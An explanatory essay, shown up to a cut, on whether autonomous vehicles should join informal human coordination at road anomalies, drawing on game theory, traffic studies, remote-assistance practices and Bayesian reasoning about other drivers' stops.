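# Should autonomous vehicles join informal collective human responses to road anomalies?

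## What does it mean for a vehicle to join an informal response?

An autonomous vehicle (AV) drives itself entirely under stated conditions. Robotaxis are AVs that carry paying passengers with no human driver on board. Waymo, one robotaxi company, had a fleet of 3,000 in February 2026 and gave more than 400,000 rides a week, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). These vehicles share the street with people, who do many things that no sign requires.

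Suppose a mattress slides off a pickup on a two-lane road with a solid line down the middle. The three cars behind it stop. One driver gets out and starts dragging the mattress to the verge. Another stands in the road, holds up a palm to the oncoming traffic and waves the queue through the opposite lane, a few cars at a time. Nobody appointed either of them. Two minutes later the road is clear and everyone has driven off.

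The fallen mattress is a road anomaly, an event that ordinary signs, signals and lane markings do not cover. Dead traffic lights, crashes and rescues are other examples. What the drivers do about the mattress is an informal collective response, which is coordinated behaviour by several road users that arises on the spot, with nobody in charge. If a robotaxi is fourth in the queue, its software has to interpret the stopped cars, the person hauling the mattress and the waving arm, and then the vehicle has to move or stay where it is.

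### Four sources of guidance

A driver in that queue can look to written rules, instructions from someone with legal authority, informal norms, and whatever the people present have just improvised. These usually agree, but in an anomaly they differ.

The solid line is a written rule that ordinarily forbids crossing into the opposite lane, but a person with legal authority can set such a rule aside. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a survey of incidents in which AVs stopped badly, notes that police officers may overrule traffic lights, halt cars in the middle of an intersection or direct them by hand into a lane they would not normally use. Workers in a work zone and traffic guards have similar powers. The driver waving cars past the mattress has no such authority, although the gesture may be exactly the same. People tell who has authority by uniforms, flashing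 lights, barricades and the rest of the scene.

Informal norms are unwritten patterns of driving that people follow and expect from others, whether or not they are legal. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why nobody could predict real traffic from the law alone. First, the law leaves gaps. It forbids a driver changing lanes in a jam from hitting anyone, but does not specify how the driver and the neighbours should negotiate the space. Second, drivers break the law in small ways that keep traffic moving, for instance by crossing a solid white line to get past a car waiting to turn left. At the mattress, the norm is that the two directions take turns, and drivers arrive already expecting this.

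The particular arrangement is new, however. It relies on shared norms, such as roughly what a wave means, but who is waving, how wide the gap is, and how many cars go at a time are specific to that place and those few minutes. A vehicle cannot find these details on a map or learn them in advance.

So the robotaxi is being waved across a line it is not allowed to cross. If a police officer then arrives and raises a hand, the wave no longer counts. Researchers often discuss these matters as social compliance, which means driving as other road users reasonably expect, in addition to avoiding collisions and obeying written rules. Dong, van Arem and Farah (2025), in *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles*, describe it as behaving predictably and meeting the social expectations of others, and they include local driving cultures and both formal and informal rules. This tells a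 designer what to respect but not which should take priority, which is the difficulty at the mattress. Wang and colleagues want AVs to understand the norms that drivers follow, but they explicitly deny that AVs should break traffic regulations to fit in. An AV could therefore understand an informal response without joining every part of it.

### Four ways of taking part

A vehicle can join an informal response by noticing it, holding back for it, copying it, or starting it. It may be fit to do some of these but not others.

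Noticing a response means representing the scene as one coordinated event, rather than just as three stationary cars and two pedestrians. This is harder than it sounds. Brown (2024), in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, points out that driving software sorts the world into broad categories such as car, cyclist and pedestrian, so it puts a person marching in a demonstration in the same category as a person running after a bus. It would also group the person dragging the mattress with the one directing traffic, though one is in the way and the other is offering a way through.

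Holding back requires less of the software. The vehicle waits and leaves room for the person on foot. It does not need to know why the others have stopped, only that their stopping is a reason to wait. But that reason no longer applies if the cars ahead turn out to be parked, and a vehicle that keeps holding back could be stuck behind them for a long time.

Copying means doing what the other vehicles do, such as following the third car round through the opposite lane. Accepting a wave-through, where one road user gives up priority and invites another to go, also counts as copying, because the vehicle takes its turn in a pattern that others have set. Landolfi and Dragan (2018), in *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, built a simulated car that copies its neighbours. Its planner already scores possible movements for safety and progress. From that score, Landolfi and Dragan subtract a penalty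 for differing from the average movement of nearby cars, divided by the variance among those cars. The penalty is therefore close to zero when the neighbours all do different things, but large enough to override the car's own plan when they all swerve at the same spot. If the neighbours share a speed but head in different directions, the car matches only their speed.

An AV may also be the first to arrive, with nobody to copy. It cannot drag a mattress off the road, but it can stop well short with its hazard lights on, or leave a gap that shows oncoming drivers where to go. Brown lists gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping as the elements from which drivers build offers and requests. An AV produces all of these even when its designers did not intend them as signals, so it can start an informal response by accident. Wang and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that waits a fixed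 three seconds at every stop sign, which leaves other drivers wondering why it does not go.

### How an AV drives, and who helps it

In most designs the driving software works in stages, as Tandon and colleagues describe. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) feed a perception stage, which detects and classifies the objects around the vehicle. A prediction stage estimates where those objects will go. A planning stage computes a path that avoids them and obeys traffic law, and a control stage turns the path into steering, acceleration and braking. Some newer systems use a single model trained to do much of this at once, so the stages are less distinct, though the same tasks still have to be done.

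The mattress can cause trouble in perception, prediction or planning. The perception system may detect an object but fail to identify its type. The prediction system may forecast that the person in the road will finish crossing, as pedestrians do, when that person is about to walk backwards pulling a heavy load. The planning system may have no path forward that avoids crossing the solid line.

Each AV also has an operational design domain. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in 2026, defines this as the operating conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system, including limits on weather, time of day and type of road. The manufacturer must describe the domain in its safety case, the structured argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The domain does little to settle what should happen at the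 mattress. A dry two-lane road in the afternoon is within the domain before the mattress falls and probably still is afterwards, because a manufacturer that excluded every obstructed street could not operate in cities.

Nobody in a robotaxi can take the wheel, but the vehicle can request remote assistance, which is advice or information from a human elsewhere who does not steer. California's rules distinguish a remote assistant, who may give the vehicle information, advice or a revised goal, from a remote driver, who brakes and steers in real time. Companies' policies on remote driving differ slightly. Interiano (2026) told Senator Edward Markey in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that staff at the trucking company Aurora cannot drive its trucks remotely, and that a truck acts on their suggestions only when it can do so safely. Tesla permits remote driving at up to 10 miles per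 hour as a last resort.

Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time, or one for every forty-odd vehicles in its fleet. They answer questions sent by the vehicles but do not watch them continuously. According to Waymo's letter to the senator, their tasks range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path round an obstacle. An answer takes seconds on average, and the software usually resolves the question before the answer arrives. The software can also reject or delay the advice, as it did in one filmed case where a cyclist was about to enter the suggested path. Waymo's *Getting ready for more early riders in Phoenix* (2018) already described a car that stops at a blocked road and asks a human to confirm the blockage before it plots another route.

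This arrangement ought to work well for a single mattress, because a human who sees the scene through the vehicle's cameras will understand it immediately. Only the companies know how much AVs depend on such help. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven of them how often their assistants step in, and all seven refused to answer, according to the office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The advice can be wrong, as it was when a Waymo vehicle in Austin passed a school bus with its stop sign out. It can also be slow when many vehicles need it at once. During San Francisco's 2025 blackout, Waymo's cars sent a spike of requests and some stood still for longer than usual, The Spokesman-Review reported.

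When the trip cannot or should not continue, the AV enters a minimal risk condition. Under California's rules, this is a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. Waymo tells its riders that the car will pull over or, if necessary, stop in the road.

### Stopping is also a move

A stopped vehicle won't drive into anyone, and stopping may be the best option if its sensors have failed. But Tandon and colleagues observe that this reasoning assumes everyone else can adapt to a stationary vehicle. During a storm in Austin, several AVs pulled over as designed and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp.

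When a car stops, other people have to work out whether it has broken down, is yielding, or is about to go, and then respond. Hannah Pelikan, who studies human–robot interaction at Linköping University, says in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) that human interaction has no "time-out mode". A person who hesitates in a doorway is still taking part in deciding who goes first. Brown, who works with Pelikan, has filmed AVs at American four-way stops waiting too long, setting off at the same moment as another car, and then stopping again.

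*Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (University of Copenhagen, 2023) describes a better-known example, from a study by Brown and two colleagues of 18 hours of footage in 70 YouTube videos. A family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street. The car slows, and the two adults wave it on, but it stops beside them for 11 seconds. The family reasonably takes this as an offer to let them cross and steps out, but then the car starts to move and they jump back onto the pavement. Enthusiasts chose and uploaded the clips, and the cars in them date from 2023 or earlier, so the study is good evidence of how a cautious stop can go wrong but no evidence of how often this happens today.

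The definition of a minimal risk condition leaves open whether a vehicle stopped in a traffic lane has reached one. A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) proposes splitting the term in two. The *attainable* condition is the best that the vehicle's driving system can manage in its current state, and the *expected* condition is the best that a working system could manage with the same vehicle on the same road. If a driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic, the two are the same, because no system could reach the shoulder. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the two differ. The damaged system may only be able to stop in the lane, but a working one would have pulled off the road, so stopping in the lane counts as a failure of the system.

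By this distinction, the mattress case is like the deer case. The road is passable, since other cars are passing, and the vehicle is sound. If the robotaxi ends its trip in the lane because its software cannot interpret someone's wave, the problem is the software. The people at the scene then have to steer traffic around both the mattress and the robotaxi, and they can drag only the mattress to the side of the road.

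Stopping is not wrong in itself. The first three drivers also stopped, which made room to get the road working again. Their stop helped because everyone could see its purpose and because they were ready to move again when the arrangement required it.

### Two opposite errors

An AV can fail to join when it should, and it can join when it should not.

An AV can fail to join by driving on as well as by hesitating. In one of Landolfi and Dragan's simulated scenarios, a car has stalled in the lane and the AV's sensors miss it. Three human drivers ahead swerve. The ordinary AV treats them only as objects to avoid, carries straight on and crashes, while the copying version swerves with the others. In another scenario, an ambulance approaches and every human driver moves to the right, but the ordinary AV lacks that rule and stays in the way. An AV that sits behind the mattress while someone waves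 at it also fails to act on what nearby people are doing.

Landolfi and Dragan also show the opposite error. Three cars ahead of the AV leave the highway by an exit. The AV's route goes straight on, but the three agree so strongly that the copying version follows them off. Participants in the accompanying user studies forgave such mistakes and still preferred the copying car. But a wrong exit only adds a few minutes to the trip. Following a queue past a stopped school bus, or accepting a wave from someone who has not seen the motorcycle, could kill someone, and tolerance for a detour is weak evidence that people would accept those errors.

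People can disagree about whether joining or not joining is the error. In another scenario, all the human drivers slightly exceed the speed limit, and the copying car speeds up towards their speed. Landolfi and Dragan count this as a benefit, because a slower car may hold up traffic. Someone who ranks written rules above informal norms would say the car should not have joined.

A vehicle that copies its neighbours uses the same calculation when it swerves with them around a hazard and when it wrongly follows them off an exit. Low variance in their behaviour means that they are acting alike, but they could be avoiding a hazard or going home the same way. If a designer gives copying more weight, the vehicle will hit fewer unseen obstacles but take more wrong exits, and giving it less weight will do the reverse. To reduce both errors at once, the vehicle needs better evidence about why its neighbours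 are acting as they do.

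## How do drivers coordinate when the usual rules stop working?

A dark signal is a traffic light that has lost power. Drivers who reach one from different directions need the same few metres of road and can rarely talk to each other, so they have to predict each other's actions. Wang and colleagues define interaction in traffic similarly, as a situation in which at least two road users act as they do because both may be about to occupy the same space at the same time.

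### Conventions and focal points

Situations like this are coordination problems, in which people have several acceptable ways to act and each person wants to act in a way that fits with the others. The standard example is choosing which side of the road to drive on. Either side works if everyone picks the same one. The philosopher David Lewis used the word *convention* for a regularity in behavior that people maintain because each expects the others to conform and prefers to conform if they do. A convention can therefore last without police or any prior agreement.

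Conventions usually take time to develop, but the drivers behind the mattress had only two minutes. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that strangers can still coordinate if one option, called a focal point, stands out to all of them. Taking turns past the mattress was a focal point for these drivers.

People also apply familiar rules in unfamiliar places. In *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?*, Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021) asked 116 people in the US and Canada to imagine an automated golf cart in a shopping mall or airport, where no road rules apply. Those who imagined themselves as pedestrians wanted the cart to keep to the left of a corridor when everyone was walking the same way. Their most common reason was that faster traffic belongs on the left. Participants were responding to sketches, so their answers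 show what they expect rather than how they would behave.

The economist Robert Sugden applied the idea to a crossroads. Two drivers approach, and each can slow down or keep going. If they were exactly alike, neither would have a reason to be the one who slows down. But one comes from the right, one may arrive earlier, and one may be on a wider road. Any of these differences can determine who goes first once enough drivers rely on it. If most people give way to the right, the driver coming from the right can keep going, and the other does better to slow down. The difference need not be fair or sensible, as long as both drivers notice it and interpret it the same way. Coordination can fail when one driver goes by order of arrival and the other by the width of the road.

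The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes empirical expectations, which are beliefs about what other people will do, from normative expectations, which are beliefs about what other people think one ought to do. For example, a driver may expect most other drivers to roll through a dark traffic signal without stopping, and also expect them to be furious with anyone who jumps a queue there.

The golf-cart survey shows how far people's actions can differ from what they think others owe them. When the cart was stuck behind a walker, people in the pedestrian role mostly chose to step aside to the right. People in the passenger role mostly wanted the cart to stay where it was, and 11 of them wrote that it should not rely on others getting out of its way. A designer who had only a record of movements would see pedestrians making room and might conclude that the cart was entitled to it. Driving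 logs are therefore much weaker evidence of what people think others owe them than of what people do, which they record well.

### A game for two drivers at a dark signal

Suppose two drivers, A and B, stop at a dark signal at the same moment and their paths cross. Each can go or wait. As an illustration, say each driver loses 100 in a crash. A driver who waits while the other clears the junction loses 1. If both wait, each loses 3, because time has passed and they still have to sort out who goes.

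| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | A loses 100, B loses 100 | A loses 0, B loses 1 |
| **A waits** | A loses 1, B loses 0 | A loses 3, B loses 3 |

Suppose A goes and B waits. A loses nothing but would lose 3 by waiting. B loses 1 but would lose 100 by going. Neither can do better by switching alone, so the outcome is stable (a Nash equilibrium, in game theory). The same holds if B goes and A waits. The other two cells, where both wait or both go, are unstable because either driver would gain by switching alone.

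The game therefore has two good solutions, and the payoffs give no reason to prefer either one. If nothing distinguishes the drivers, they can only follow the same strategy. The only strategy that is stable when both follow it is to choose at random with particular odds.

To find the odds, let *p* be the probability that B goes. If A goes, A's expected loss is 100*p*. If A waits, it is 1 × *p* + 3 × (1 − *p*), which simplifies to 3 − 2*p*. A will leave the choice to chance only if the two are equal:

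100*p* = 3 − 2*p*, so *p* = 3/102, or about 2.9%.

Each driver goes about 3% of the time, so both wait about 94% of the time (0.971 × 0.971). Exactly one goes in about 6% of encounters, and they both go and crash in about one in 1,150. Each driver's expected loss is 2.9, almost as bad as a certain standoff. In either of the stable outcomes, the two drivers together lose only 1.

The 3% is also a threshold, because a driver should go only if the other driver is less than 3% likely to go. If a crash costs *C* instead of 100, the threshold becomes 3/(*C* + 2). At a more realistic *C* of 10,000, it falls to 0.03%, so strangers who can only guess what the other will do will hesitate for a long time.

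Real drivers creep forward, watch each other and revise their decisions rather than making one blind choice. They look for a reason to move their estimate across the threshold, and order of arrival and gestures can both give them one.

### What order of arrival and gestures add

"First to arrive goes first" assigns each driver a role without changing any of the losses in the table. Once both drivers know their roles, neither wants to deviate. Many American drivers are supposed to follow this rule at a dark signal. Bainbridge Review's *When traffic lights aren't working it's a 4-way stop* explains that drivers must stop and yield to anyone already in the intersection, and that if two cars arrive together, the one on the left yields. According to the column, this is difficult because drivers keep track of the order of arrival at a four-way stop but are not used to doing so at a signal.

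A small chance of a mistake about who arrived first may leave everyone at the junction waiting, even though they all accept the rule. Suppose A arrived first, but there is a 10% chance that B wrongly believes B did. A then faces a 10% chance that B will go, which is well above the threshold. A's expected loss is 10 from going and 2.8 from waiting, so A does better to wait despite having priority.

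Two drivers can settle who goes first, even if they disagree about who arrived first, when one waves the other through. Driver B's wave signals that B will wait. If driver A believes it, B is very unlikely to go, so A's best choice is to go. A wave can still fail if both drivers wave at once, since each has then offered to wait, or if A cannot tell whom B is waving at.

When one driver offers to let another go first, the longer the second driver takes to move, the more likely the first is to conclude that the second has declined. In Stockholm University's account of the filming project, Pelikan recommends that a vehicle recognise when people are making space for it and accelerate quickly to use the opening. A car that takes five seconds to interpret a wave may set off just as the person who waved gives up waiting and sets off too.

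### What drivers do at real intersections

Formal rules can leave drivers stuck even when nothing has broken. *eHMI for All* (2026), a virtual-reality experiment, uses a four-way intersection without signs or lights, where German law gives priority to the vehicle on the right and requires left-turning vehicles to yield to oncoming ones. Three vehicles can be positioned so that each must yield to another. If they all obey the law, none can move, so someone has to give up priority or take it.

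Drivers use informal norms alongside the law even where the law is clear. Björklund and Åberg asked 1,276 Swedish drivers, aged 18 to 74, how often they would yield at ten imaginary crossings. None of the crossings had a major road, so the law always required drivers to yield to traffic from the right. Their answers depended on the direction the other car came from, but also on the width of the roads and the other driver's behaviour. One group said they rarely yielded, and another said they always did. A third group mostly followed the rule, and a fourth changed its behaviour from one crossing to the next.

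A mixture like this is awkward in the dark-signal game because two drivers who always yield will produce a standoff, and two who rarely yield may crash. Drivers coordinate well when different types happen to meet, or when each can tell early which type the other is. The survey relies on what people say they do, which may flatter them. *Driver Interaction*, Björklund's thesis, adds a small field study to check such self-reports and concludes that drivers rely on informal rules as well as formal ones.

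Signs alone do not determine whether drivers yield. *Yielding behaviour and interaction at bicycle crossings* reports on 25 crossings in Swedish cities, each observed for six hours. In the preliminary results, 30% of motorists failed to yield to cyclists even where signs and road markings indicated that they should, and fewer yielded where cars were going faster. An AV that assumed drivers would obey the signs would be wrong about nearly a third of those motorists.

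The evidence on dark signals is thinner. In The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Traffic lights out?*, a reader reports that many drivers went straight through dead lights in her neighbourhood after storms cut power around Minneapolis and St. Paul. Under Minnesota's driver's manual, motorists should treat such a light as a stop sign. One reader's account doesn't show how often drivers fail to stop, but it does point to a danger. A driver who doesn't know the rule may see no indication that they must stop, while a driver on the cross street stops, counts two cars ahead, and goes when it seems to be their turn. An AV that follows the all-way-stop rule has to allow for drivers on the cross street who don't know it.

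Brown and two colleagues examined video recordings from India, Spain, France, Chile and the United States to see how road users offer and accept space through movement. A driver who slows early opens a gap, and another speeds up to take it, without either having to look at the other. Like Brown's study of YouTube clips, this one cannot show how common such exchanges are. According to Wang and colleagues, drivers often prefer implicit signals like these to waving or flashing their lights, partly because explicit signals are not always available.

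### The Pittsburgh left

Some informal norms contradict the law. In Pittsburgh, when a light turns green, drivers going straight often let the first oncoming car turn left in front of them, and may flash their headlights or wave to signal this. Pennsylvania law requires the turning driver to yield, so the manoeuvre is illegal, and residents argue about whether it is courteous or dangerous. The practice caught on because Pittsburgh is hilly and has many two-lane roads, where one car waiting to turn can hold up everyone behind it.

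The Pittsburgh left is a convention in Lewis's sense. It selects one of the game's two stable outcomes, and the law selects the other. Either would work if everyone used it, but drivers who follow different ones may collide, as when a local turns left at once and an oncoming visitor drives straight ahead.

An AV going straight on at a green light is in the same position as the visitor. It has the right of way, but an oncoming car may still turn across its path. The AV can predict the turn and hold back for a moment without making that kind of turn itself. But it has to limit this behavior to places where the custom exists. In a city without this custom, an AV that hesitated at every green light would confuse the drivers behind it and might tempt an oncoming driver to turn.

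### How a wave-through can cause a crash

Suppose a road has two lanes in each direction and traffic has backed up in the lane nearest the centre line. A driver in that queue leaves a gap and waves to an oncoming driver who wants to turn left across the road. The waving driver can promise to keep their own lane clear, but the turning driver also has to cross the outer lane, where traffic may still be moving.

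The waving driver may not have checked the outer lane, or may have checked it three seconds earlier. The queue often blocks the turning driver's view of that lane and hides the turning car from drivers in it. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 14 metres each second and needs roughly 28 metres to stop, assuming a one-second reaction and hard braking. If the front of the turning car comes into view when the approaching car is 15 metres away, braking will not prevent a crash.

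B's wave means "I will wait", but A may wrongly take it to mean "the way is clear". The wave reduces the risk from B almost to zero but does not change the risk from the other lane, *r*. In the game, going now gives A an expected loss of 100*r* and waiting gives a loss of 3, so A should go only if *r* is below 3%. A can't tell from the wave whether it is. The same problem arises when a driver waves a pedestrian across two lanes, but the pedestrian has no bodywork for protection.

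A careful driver accepts such an offer in stages, moving forward to the edge of the stopped car, looking along the next lane, and only then crossing it. The same approach suits an AV, whose cameras and lidar cannot see through a van either. The AV can trust the waving driver's promise about one lane and still treat the other as unknown. If a car is coming, the AV has to stop partway, which is awkward but safer than continuing. Drivers behind it may take its first movement as proof that the road is clear, which can start an information cascade.

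An AV can also create the same dangers as a driver who waves someone across, even without signaling. If it stops in the inner lane because its software can't determine how to proceed, someone waiting to cross may take the stop as an offer and walk into the next lane, where traffic may still be moving.

### When one of the cars has no driver

Most of the signals in the game work only if the other driver can interpret them. "The Halting Problem", by Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen, examines what happens when one party is a machine. It won a best-paper award at a 2023 conference on human–computer interaction. According to the University of Copenhagen, the researchers studied individual encounters in detail instead of coding thousands of them broadly. The family who waved a car on comes from this study. The footage showed Waymo and Tesla vehicles, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Self driving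 vehicles fall short on understanding social interactions*. Teslas of that period required a human driver, so not every clip shows a car on its own.

The AVs in the recordings most often responded to an unusual situation by stopping. Brown reports that they also stopped for trivial reasons, such as another driver being slow to enter a four-way stop or a traffic cone being slightly out of place. When two people get into a muddle like this, one of them resolves it by gesturing, sounding the horn or glancing in some direction. A stopped AV does none of this, so the other driver cannot be 97% sure that it will stay put.

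Automated cars following a human driver through an all-way stop left a longer gap, on average, than human drivers did in two datasets studied by Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024). *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* examines about 2,600 conflicts recorded by Waymo's and Lyft's automated cars. It measures the time between the first vehicle leaving the point where the paths crossed and the second reaching it. With two human drivers on crossing paths, the average was 4.1 seconds in the Waymo data and 4.7 in the Lyft data. When an automated car followed a human, the averages were 5.3 and 7.4 seconds, respectively.

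Rahmani and colleagues also estimated, moment by moment, which car would arrive first if neither changed speed. Sometimes a human driver who was due to arrive second went first, which suggests that the driver had pushed in. This happened more often with Lyft's cars than with Waymo's, which negotiated much like human drivers, probably because Lyft's cars were more timid and people noticed. But Lyft recorded its data in Palo Alto and Waymo in six cities, so local habits could explain part of the difference.

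The automated cars' caution did not make them easy to deal with, either. When one of them went first, the human driver behind it needed to brake harder than when following another human. On crossing paths, the required deceleration rose from 0.53 to 0.69 metres per second squared for Waymo and from 0.61 to 0.88 for Lyft. These are all gentle rates, so the increase is evidence of confusion more than danger. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that drivers slowed down late because they were unsure whether the automated car was yielding, although we cannot tell from trajectories what anyone was thinking.

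*Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026) compares drivers' reactions in experimental encounters at a four-way intersection with an automated car that always yields, one that never yields, and one that behaves more like a human driver. A response map is a model, fitted to each set of encounters, that predicts how hard the human driver will brake or accelerate for each position of the other car. When the automated car did not yield, drivers braked and let it pass. In one scenario with the always-yielding car, they accelerated early, then braked and waited, and finally accelerated again. A yielding car therefore has to show early that it is yielding, or drivers may stop for it unnecessarily.

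### Can a display replace a driver's gesture?

Some designers want to give AVs an external display, such as a light or icon, to show pedestrians what the vehicle is about to do. In the game, a display is useful if it moves another person's estimate across the threshold sooner than the vehicle's movement would.

It is hard to isolate the effect of a car's visual signals, because a car that is about to yield also slows down, and people may be responding to the braking. *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024) therefore varies the car's motion and appearance separately. A car appears 80 metres away, travelling at 50 kilometres per hour. After three seconds it may show a flashing pedestrian icon if it is going to yield, or a flashing vehicle icon if it is not. In other trials it moves the same way without an icon, so the experimenters can see what the icon adds. *eHMI for All* extends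 the question to drivers and cyclists. Its three-way deadlock is a good test because the vehicles' movements reveal so little about what each will do next.

Even a display that works for one pedestrian has limits at a road anomaly. Everyone in front of the car can see it, so an icon that invites a pedestrian to cross may also draw a cyclist's attention. In one of the *eHMI for All* scenarios, an AV stops for the participant while a cyclist with right of way keeps coming. The display can show the AV's intentions accurately, but the participant can still be hurt by relying on it. The same problem arises when a driver waves someone through. Since drivers mostly coordinate through movement anyway, slowing down early and obviously is probably more useful than using a display to explain an ambiguous stop.

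### Will people exploit a car that always yields?

Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that pedestrians will take advantage of autonomous vehicles' caution. Pedestrians today usually let cars go first, even at crossings where they have priority, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. An autonomous vehicle is neither and will stop if it has room, so a pedestrian who knows this can step out at will. Millard-Ball compares riding in such a car to "driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children" (quoted in UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*). The result might be gridlocked city centres, fenced-off pavements, or streets where pedestrians dominate. Millard-Ball sees the last as an opportunity for planners.

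The dark-signal game gives the same result. If B is an AV that always waits, A should always go. This is one of the two stable outcomes, and in a single encounter the pair is no worse off than if the AV went first. But the AV is always the one that waits, so a steady stream of people can hold it in place indefinitely.

The argument assumes that people can tell which cars are driverless. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports Millard-Ball's caveat that they may not be able to while AVs are being introduced. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) cites an earlier finding that drivers treated automated cars differently only when they could identify them by sight. The Waymo and Lyft cars in Rahmani's data were easy to spot because of their roof sensors.

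People sometimes test autonomous vehicles deliberately. *Empowering Autonomous Shuttles with Next-Generation Infrastructure* (2024) describes a trade-fair demonstration where pedestrians walked out against a red light in 65 of 208 crossings. Most of them seemed to be testing the automated shuttle, and some of the resulting delays exceeded 40 seconds. But trade-fair visitors come to see what the machines can do, and commuters who pass the same shuttle every morning might lose interest.

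*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 cut-ins ahead of a Waymo car in ordinary traffic with 3,172 ahead of a human driver. The median gap was 7.6 metres in front of the Waymo car and 9.6 metres in front of a human driver. The difference remained when the researchers compared only cars travelling at similar speeds.

Alhuraish and colleagues accept that drivers may be exploiting the AV or may simply have learned that it brakes reliably. They add that Waymo's cars leave more room ahead of them, which may affect the gaps that people take. The result is less alarming because gaps under 5 metres were rarer in front of the Waymo cars, at 9.1% against 14.4%. The median driver cutting in was also travelling about 7 kilometres per hour faster than the AV, so the gap would usually have been widening.

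In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested a possible remedy on 27 people. In their model, a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same point in steps, and at each step both choose to go fast or slow. Each becomes more likely to yield as they get closer, but there is always a small chance that either won't, so the pedestrian cannot count on the vehicle to give way. The researchers programmed a small automated vehicle to follow these rules, and each participant crossed its path 20 times.

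Pedestrians won 57% of the contested moments, and the closer they were to the vehicle, the more likely they were to have yielded, much as the model predicts. The win rate means little, because the experimenter kept moving the vehicle's starting point to make the contests even. There was also little danger, since the vehicle moved at 0.2 metres per second, participants took small steps from tile to tile, and a person on board could cut the power at any time. Participants behaved as if a collision were only as bad as a three-second delay, which is implausible for a real car. In the three cases that needed an emergency stop, they admitted that they had been testing the person with the switch.

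The remedy would be hard to defend ethically, because it gives a robotaxi a deliberate chance of hitting someone. Soni and Fox suggest that a vehicle might only need to come uncomfortably close, because people dislike having their personal space invaded. Human drivers use a milder version when they creep forward to show that they want their turn, but can still stop if nobody gives way.

Some people help robots rather than exploit them. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of robots in transit spaces, notes that earlier research repeatedly found people clearing a path for robots and adapting to their movements. In the Swiss town of Sion, pedestrians stopped and stepped aside for a self-driving shuttle being tested there. The same vehicle may meet people who want to provoke it and people who want to help it through. If it waits the same way for both, it will frustrate the helpers and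 reward the provokers.

Always yielding probably delays an AV most at a road anomaly. On an ordinary street, a light or a break in the traffic eventually gives a car that always yields its turn. At a dark signal or beside a mattress in the road, drivers get turns only by offering and taking them. Each new arrival who sees the AV waiting can reasonably go ahead of it, without meaning to bully it, and the drivers stuck behind the AV lose their turns as well.

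## When is what other drivers do good evidence about the road?

Drivers watch one another to find out who will go next, as they do at a dead traffic light, but also to learn about the road. If a van in the next lane brakes sharply just before a crosswalk, a driver who can't see past it will usually slow down too, because someone may be crossing in front of the van. An AV can't see past the van either, but it can measure the van's braking precisely.

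### The odds of a hidden hazard

How much an AV should conclude from one braking van depends on how common hidden hazards are and how often drivers stop for other reasons. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose 2% of such approaches have a hidden hazard, and a driver who can see the spot stops 90% of the time if there is one and 5% of the time if there isn't, perhaps to drop off a passenger.

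In 1,000 approaches, 20 have a hazard, and the driver stops in 18 of them. The other 980 have no hazard, but the driver still stops in 49. That makes 67 stops, and 18 of them are for a real hazard, or about 27%. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

P(hazard, given a stop) = (0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27

The probability that a driver stops is 90% with a hazard and 5% without one, so each independent stop multiplies the odds of a hazard by 18. The odds start at 1 to 49. The first stop raises them to 18 to 49, a probability of about 27%, and three independent stops raise them to 5,832 to 49, or about 99%. But if the second and third drivers stopped only because there was a stationary car in front of them, they would have stopped with or without a hazard. Their stops then add no evidence, and the probability stays at about 27%.

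| Cars stopped | Each driver judged the road independently | Later drivers queued behind the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 87% | 27% |
| 3 | 99% | 27% |

An AV that counts stopped cars without asking why they stopped can therefore be almost certain of a hazard that probably isn't there.

The same arithmetic applies to cars that keep going. One driver who passes the spot without stopping lowers the chance of a hazard from 2% to about 0.2%. Three who do so independently lower it to about 1 in 42,000. But if the second and third were just following the first, the chance is still about 0.2%, and an AV that treats all three as independent will estimate it about 90 times too low. This is the more dangerous error, because it makes the AV more likely to drive on.

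The starting chance also matters. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a girl who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV on her way to school, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, according to Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby, which made a hidden child more likely even before any driver reacted. If the starting chance near a school is 10% instead of 2%, one stopped car raises it to 67%.

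### Using drivers as sensors

Robotics researchers have built this kind of inference into the maps that vehicles use. An occupancy grid divides the ground around a vehicle into small squares and gives each a probability of being occupied. Lidar can show whether the squares it reaches are occupied, but the ones behind the van stay unknown.

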